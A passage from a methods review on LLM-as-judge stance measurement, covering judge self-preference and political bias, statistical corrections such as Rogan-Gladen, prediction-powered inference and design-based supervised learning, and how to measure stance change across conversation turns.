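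Khetan and Khetan acknowledge the conflict for Claude and try to reduce it by averaging the three judges, whose weighted kappas with each other were 0.84 to 0.91. Averaging reduces such a bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge moved its own family's score nine points toward the centre, the average score for each of those three families would still move three points. Models from Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba would get no such benefit. High agreement across all answers doesn't rule this out, because each judge's own family accounts for only a small part of the data.

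A better check is to have judges from two developers score both developers' models. Suppose judge A scores developer A's models an average of 1.0 point from neutral and developer B's models 2.0 points from neutral, while judge B scores them 1.8 and 1.6 points from neutral. If one judge were stricter by a constant amount, both would show the same difference between the developers' models. Instead, developer B's models are 1.0 point further from neutral than developer A's by judge A's scores, but 0.2 points closer by judge B's.

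The two differences are 1.2 points apart, which is the two judges' combined leniency if nothing else contributes to the gap. The comparison can't show how much each judge contributes, or rule out that each understands its own family's wording better. Human labels can address both problems, and a judge from a third developer helps show which one is lenient.

### Does a judge's own view distort its scores?

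Researchers often infer from a model's political opinions that it will misread political texts. Chalkidis argued that a judge's leanings can't be separated from its labels, and so used models from China, the European Union and the United States as judges. Khetan and Khetan chose judges from across the political spectrum for the same reason.

A model's opinion on a question doesn't show that it will be biased when labelling answers to that question, because expressing an opinion and recognizing one are different tasks. A model that supports abolishing the death penalty may have no trouble labelling "the state should keep the death penalty" as opposition to abolition. The model's opinion also doesn't predict the direction of its errors. A judge that treats abolition as common sense might label a mildly abolitionist answer neutral, which moves the score away from the judge's own view. It might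 also read support for abolition into an ambiguous answer, which moves the score toward that view. If either error counts as confirmation that a judge's opinions bias its labels, that theory is very hard to refute.

Model judges developed in different countries have produced similar scores so far. In Guey and colleagues' study of disputes between the United States and China, the main judge was GPT-4o mini, which had the most pro-US stance of the 11 models tested. A Chinese-developed model rescored the 1,505 free-text answers. The two judges gave the same score to 97.9% of them, with a weighted kappa of 0.886 and an average difference of 0.027 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

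However, most of those answers probably took no side. The tested models had four options, none neutral, so a neutral score almost always came from a free-text reply or a refusal. About 7% of the 19,712 answers (roughly 1,380) were neutral or refusals, which implies that around nine in ten of the 1,505 free-text answers took no position. The 97.9% agreement therefore mainly shows that both judges could recognize a non-answer. They disagreed on about 32 answers, and if all of these took a side, the judges disagreed on around one in five of the answers that took a side.

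Guey and colleagues had a person label 150 answers, selected to include many on which the judges disagreed. GPT-4o mini matched the person's label on 82.7% of the answers and chose the opposite side on seven (4.7%). Seven reversals are too few to test for political bias, since even a six-to-one split toward one country could easily be chance. A biased judge could not have changed the study's overall results much, because the tested models had chosen a listed option in 92% of their answers.

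Chalkidis's three judges agreed least on the war between Russia and Ukraine, with an alpha of 0.60 for templated prompts and 0.72 for model-written ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese judge, differed most from the other two. Chalkidis considers this pattern consistent with judges' leanings affecting their labels.

A narrow range of answers, which lowers alpha by itself, could also explain the low agreement. With templated prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's average stance on the war was pro-Ukraine for every type of request, ranging from 0.79 to 1.92 on a scale that ends at 2. The answers to model-written prompts varied more, which would explain their higher alpha, although on most other topics those answers were harder to score.

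DeepSeek's deviations were also small. Its averages differed from the panel's by a mean of 0.07 points and a maximum of 0.32. The panel's majority vote included DeepSeek's own labels, which makes these differences look smaller. DeepSeek leaned 0.04 points toward Russia, but also 0.04 toward the United States and Israel in their conflict with Iran. The second lean would be unexpected if the judge simply repeated its home country's politics.

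*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence about whose readings the models match. It compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual people's ratings of online comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. The human coders' gender, race and education made little difference to how often the models agreed with them, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. The groups that the models matched slightly better varied by dataset.

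Disagreement among the human coders predicted the models' agreement with them far better. Brown and colleagues measured this disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when all coders choose the same label and, with two labels, 1 when they split evenly. Part of this result is arithmetic. If ten coders split five to five, either label will match only five of them, so low agreement on such texts does not mean that the model made an error. The study did not include the coders' political views or any stance task, so it can't show that judges read political texts fairly.

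To show that a judge's view causes its errors, researchers would first measure many judges' stances on a proposition, then have all of them score the same answers, which already have careful human labels. They would then calculate each judge's average signed error (the judge's score minus the human score). If opinions distort scoring, judges with different stances should have different signed errors, and these differences should disappear on topics where the judges' stances are the same.

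Guey and colleagues had already measured 11 models' stances on the same seven topics. They could have tested whether a judge's own stance affects its scoring errors by having all 11 models score a common set of human-labelled answers. Two or three judges would be too few for this test, because they also differ in size, training and general accuracy, and any of these could explain a difference in their errors.

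Changing a judge's opinion experimentally would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could train two copies of the same model to support opposite sides of a proposition, check that both still follow the codebook equally well on unrelated topics, and compare their errors on mirrored answers. If the copies gave the same scores, the opinion would not be distorting the judge's reading. If their scores differed, the direction of the difference would show whether judges tend to score texts as closer to their own view than they are, or to score their own view as neutral.

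## From individual scores to claims about a model

Researchers usually combine scores to support broader claims, such as that a model opposes a proposition, that two models differ, or that a model's stance moved during a conversation. Each of these claims rests on a share or an average of many scores. Collecting more answers reduces the random error in these figures but not the systematic error. A judge that misses 30% of the answers opposing abolition of the death penalty will still miss about 30% of them in a sample of 100,000.

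### Correcting a share

Suppose a judge sorts answers about abolition into "against" and everything else. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of "against" answers that it labels "against", and its specificity (Sp) is the share of the other answers that it correctly leaves out. Careful human coding decides which answers really are "against". If their true share is *π*, the share *q* that the judge reports consists of the "against" answers it catches and the other answers it mislabels:

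*q* = Se × *π* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If *q* is 0.40, Se is 0.70 and Sp is 0.95, the true share is 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. A minority of the answers are labelled as opposing abolition, but the best estimate is that a slight majority oppose it.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They show that the direction of the error depends on the true share. The judge in this example overstates the "against" share when the true share is below about 14%, because there are few "against" answers to miss and many others to mislabel as "against". Above 14%, it understates the share.

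Differences between two shares always shrink. Subtracting one reported share from another gives

*q*₂ − *q*₁ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (*π*₂ − *π*₁)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Here it is 0.65, so a true change of 20 points is measured as 13 points.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because researchers must estimate Se and Sp from human-coded answers. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers, and people code 100 "against" answers and 100 others to measure its error rates. The raw share of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 1 point, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. The corrected share of 54% has a margin of about 8 points, so the data don't establish that a majority of the answers oppose abolition. In simulations with a different judge, Lee and colleagues found that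 intervals around the raw share almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Human codes for a random 200 answers could also give a direct estimate of the share, without a judge. Its margin of error would be about 7 points, slightly smaller than the corrected judge's. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for its corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human codes alone, even in the most favourable case, when the answers split evenly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and none met this condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

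Scales with more than two labels need a full table of error rates, showing how often the judge mistakes each true label for each of the others. Every row needs enough human codes, which are hard to get for rare labels.

### Comparing models that hedge differently

Dividing by *J* recovers a true difference only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets of answers. Equal error rates are doubtful when one model hedges more than the other, because a hedged stance is easier to miss. In this invented example, specificity is 95% for both models.

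| | Blunt model | Hedging model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True "against" share | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 60% | |
| Share the judge reports | 47.5% | 32.5% | 15 points |
| Corrected with an average sensitivity of 75% | 60.7% | 39.3% | 21 points |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The models have identical stances, but the raw labels show a gap of 15 points, and a correction that applies the same error rates to each model widens it to 21.

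Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose correct answers are known. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it came out 12.7 points behind on the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

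Correcting each model separately removed the false result but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. The errors may be smaller or larger when comparing stances than when comparing exam answers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but the correction can also be wrong when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead. A study that compares models' stances should therefore have people code answers from each model.

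### Correcting an average with a human-coded sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for predictions from any machine-learning system, and they note that its formula for an average is the "difference estimator" of survey research. The judge scores every answer, people code a random subsample, and the researcher calculates

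Corrected average = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score) in the subsample

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 of a model's answers at an average of 5.8 on a 0–10 scale. People code another 200 answers drawn at random from the same collection. The human scores average 6.5, and the judge's scores for these 200 average 5.9. The judge's scores are 0.6 points too low on average, so the corrected average is 5.8 + 0.6 = 6.4.

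The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*ᵈ² / *n* + *s*ʲ² / *N*)

where *n* is the number of human-coded answers, *N* is the number of other answers, *s*ᵈ is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge differences and *s*ʲ is that of the judge's scores. If *s*ᵈ is 1.2 and *s*ʲ is 2.0, the margin is 0.17 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the 200 human codes alone would give a margin of 0.35, and matching 0.17 would take roughly 800 of them.

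A judge whose errors vary more than the human scores would make the estimate less precise than the human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, *λ*:

Human average + *λ* × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the subsample)

Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimator (here 6.5 + 5.8 − 5.9 = 6.4). The method chooses *λ* from the data to reduce the margin of error, so a poor judge gets little weight. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions reduce efficiency but not validity, provided that the predictions do not depend on the data used for the correction. Researchers therefore can't tune a judge's instructions on 200 human-coded answers and then use the same 200 to correct its average. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning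 the number of human codes.

The correction also applies only to the model it was estimated for. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. When 54% of a model's answers are "against", the judge's reported share is 14 points too low, but when 20% are "against", it is only 2 points too low. Reusing the 14-point correction on the second model would be wrong even if the judge's error rates were the same for both. Rogan and Gladen's formula would be correct in that case. For stance, though, it is usually safer to code a new sample for each model than to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for all models.

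Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), extends the idea to regressions, such as one that tests whether a model's stance depends on the user's politics. Each answer first gets a prediction of its human score, based on the judge's score and other known features. If people have coded the answer, the method replaces the prediction with

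Prediction + (human score − prediction) / probability of selection for human coding

Suppose ten similar answers each have a predicted score of 6, and each has a 10% chance of being chosen for human coding. People code one of them and score it 8. Its new value is 6 + (8 − 6) / 0.1 = 26, which is outside the 0–10 scale. The other nine stay at 6, so the ten values now average 8, as they should if the coded answer is typical of the others.

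Researchers can have people code half of the hedged answers and only 5% of the plain ones, as long as they choose at random within each group and record the selection probabilities. A hand-picked sample, or one that contains only the answers on which judges disagree, can't be used to correct the average for the whole collection.

Both methods treat the human codes as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this assumption for the common case where two people code a sample and an expert reviews part of it. Its method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automated ones. The expert has to review some answers on which the coders agreed, although disagreements can have a higher chance of selection. Many stance studies, including IssueBench, send only disagreements to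 a third person, so they cannot measure how often two coders agree on a wrong label.

In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, Chew and Williams found that their method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the coders' labels were informative. They define the true label as the one the review procedure would assign. This definition suits stance because no outside fact can settle whether an answer is "mostly for" or neutral.

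### How often the choice of model and prompt changed the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often automated labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. The title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including two on stance and several on ideology. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

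They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted a conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

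The error rate was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Each figure is an average over hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and hypotheses where they showed none. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed the right difference, the estimate of its size was off by an average of 41%.

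A dishonest researcher could get much worse results by choosing the model and prompt that favor a desired conclusion. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, since 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. They are good evidence that unreported choices are dangerous, but weaker evidence about the quality of any one judge.

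The 31% includes any result whose p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance) moves from 0.04 to 0.06, even if the two estimates are almost identical. Errors were most common near the conventional threshold of 0.05. The models are from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 generation, so newer judges may do better. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and those texts are probably the most similar to hedged answers.

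On some tasks, models with an F1 above 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions more than half the time, because their few errors fell unevenly across the groups being compared. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion.

The researchers also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Wording may still matter, because their analysis considered only whether a prompt was detailed and whether it included examples. It also held accuracy constant, and all of its factors together explained only 15% of the variation.

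The researchers tested 21 ways to reduce the risk with human labels. Using only 100 randomly chosen human labels cut false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–38% for uncorrected automated labels. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points over uncorrected labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Choosing the model that was most accurate on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

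This is compatible with the claim that prediction-powered inference gets more precision from the same human labels, because the gain depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the human scores. In the invented example above, that correlation was high (about 0.88). With a weaker judge or a small sample, the correction may add more noise than information. A stance study should report both the corrected estimate and the estimate from human codes alone, so that readers can see whether the judge helped.

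Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results for every combination. A stance study should therefore repeat its main comparison with each judge and each version of the codebook prompt. A difference that appears with only one judge or prompt reflects how the judge scores rather than the stance of the model being scored.

### Measuring change during a conversation

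During a conversation, a model's answers may become easier or harder to score as well as move toward one side. Suppose 60% of a model's answers oppose abolition both at the start and after the user presses for a direct reply. The early answers hedge and the later ones are blunt, so the judge's sensitivity to opposition rises from 55% to 85%, while its specificity stays at 95%. The judge would then label 35% of the early answers and 53% of the later ones as opposed, an increase of 18 points even though the true share did not change.

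Fu and colleagues compared different prompts, not successive turns. They assume that any judge bias stays about the same across conditions, so that subtracting one score from another removes it. Subtraction removes a constant shift, but not compression or a change in sensitivity. Human coders can check for these problems by scoring both turns in a random sample of conversations. Suppose the judge's scores move by an average of 0.5 points across all conversations, while in the sample the human scores move by 1.1 points and the judge's by 0.6. Prediction-powered inference then gives a corrected move of 1.0 points. When the model refuses in some turns, the study should also state which conversations each average includes.

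The same version of the judge has to score every turn, because an update halfway through could look like a change in the model's stance. Benoit and colleagues warn that commercial models change in ways outsiders can't see. Their software records the exact version of each model, and they could download and archive the files of open-weight models. If a judge changes before scoring is complete, the researcher should rescore all the turns.

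The judge should score turns from all conversations in one shuffled order, with a separate request for each turn. If it scored every first turn on Monday and every fifth turn on Friday, a change in the service during the week could be mistaken for an effect of turn number. If it scored a whole conversation in one request, its later scores might be biased toward the earlier ones or toward a plausible trend across turns.

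Researchers also have to decide whether the judge sees earlier turns, and report their choice. Hiding them can cause misreadings like those of the one-word replies in Timoneda's study. But a judge that has just read a strong argument for abolition may read support into a neutral follow-up, or score a small concession as a large retreat. A reasonable compromise is to show the proposition and the user's latest message but hide the model's earlier answers, and to flag replies that still can't be scored. Scoring a sample with and without the earlier turns would show how much they affect the scores.

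Repeated scoring shows how much of an apparent change is noise from the judge. Setting the temperature to zero is not enough to remove it, since Benoit and colleagues still saw small differences between runs with some models. If repeated scores of one answer have a standard deviation of *s*, and the researcher averages *k* scores for each turn, the noise in the difference between two turns has a standard deviation of

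*s* × √(2 / *k*)

With an *s* of 0.6 and one score per turn, the 95% margin for the change in one conversation is about 1.7 points, so a one-point move could easily be noise. Averaging five scores per turn reduces the margin to about 0.7. Repeated scoring doesn't show whether the tested model would move again in a new run of the conversation, so the researcher also has to rerun the conversations.

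Standard errors have to account for the similarity between turns in the same conversation. Suppose a study has 50 conversations of ten turns each, and the scores of any two turns in a conversation correlate at 0.5. For estimating the model's average stance, the 500 scores are then worth only about 91 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the average look far more precise than it is.

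When a researcher measures change between two turns, treating the turns as unrelated has the opposite effect and makes the standard error too large. Two turns from the same conversation share much of their variation, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it. If the scores at each turn have a standard deviation of 2 and the two turns have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average change across the 50 conversations is 0.28. Treating the turns as unrelated would give 0.40, and the study could then miss a real shift.

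A bootstrap that resamples whole conversations handles both cases. The researcher draws 50 conversations at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Doing this perhaps a thousand times shows how much the result varies. Fiedler applies the same principle to model comparisons by keeping both models' answers to a question together. If the 50 conversations come from only five scripts, each run ten times, the scripts are the units to resample, and five are too few to support a general claim about how the model behaves under pressure.
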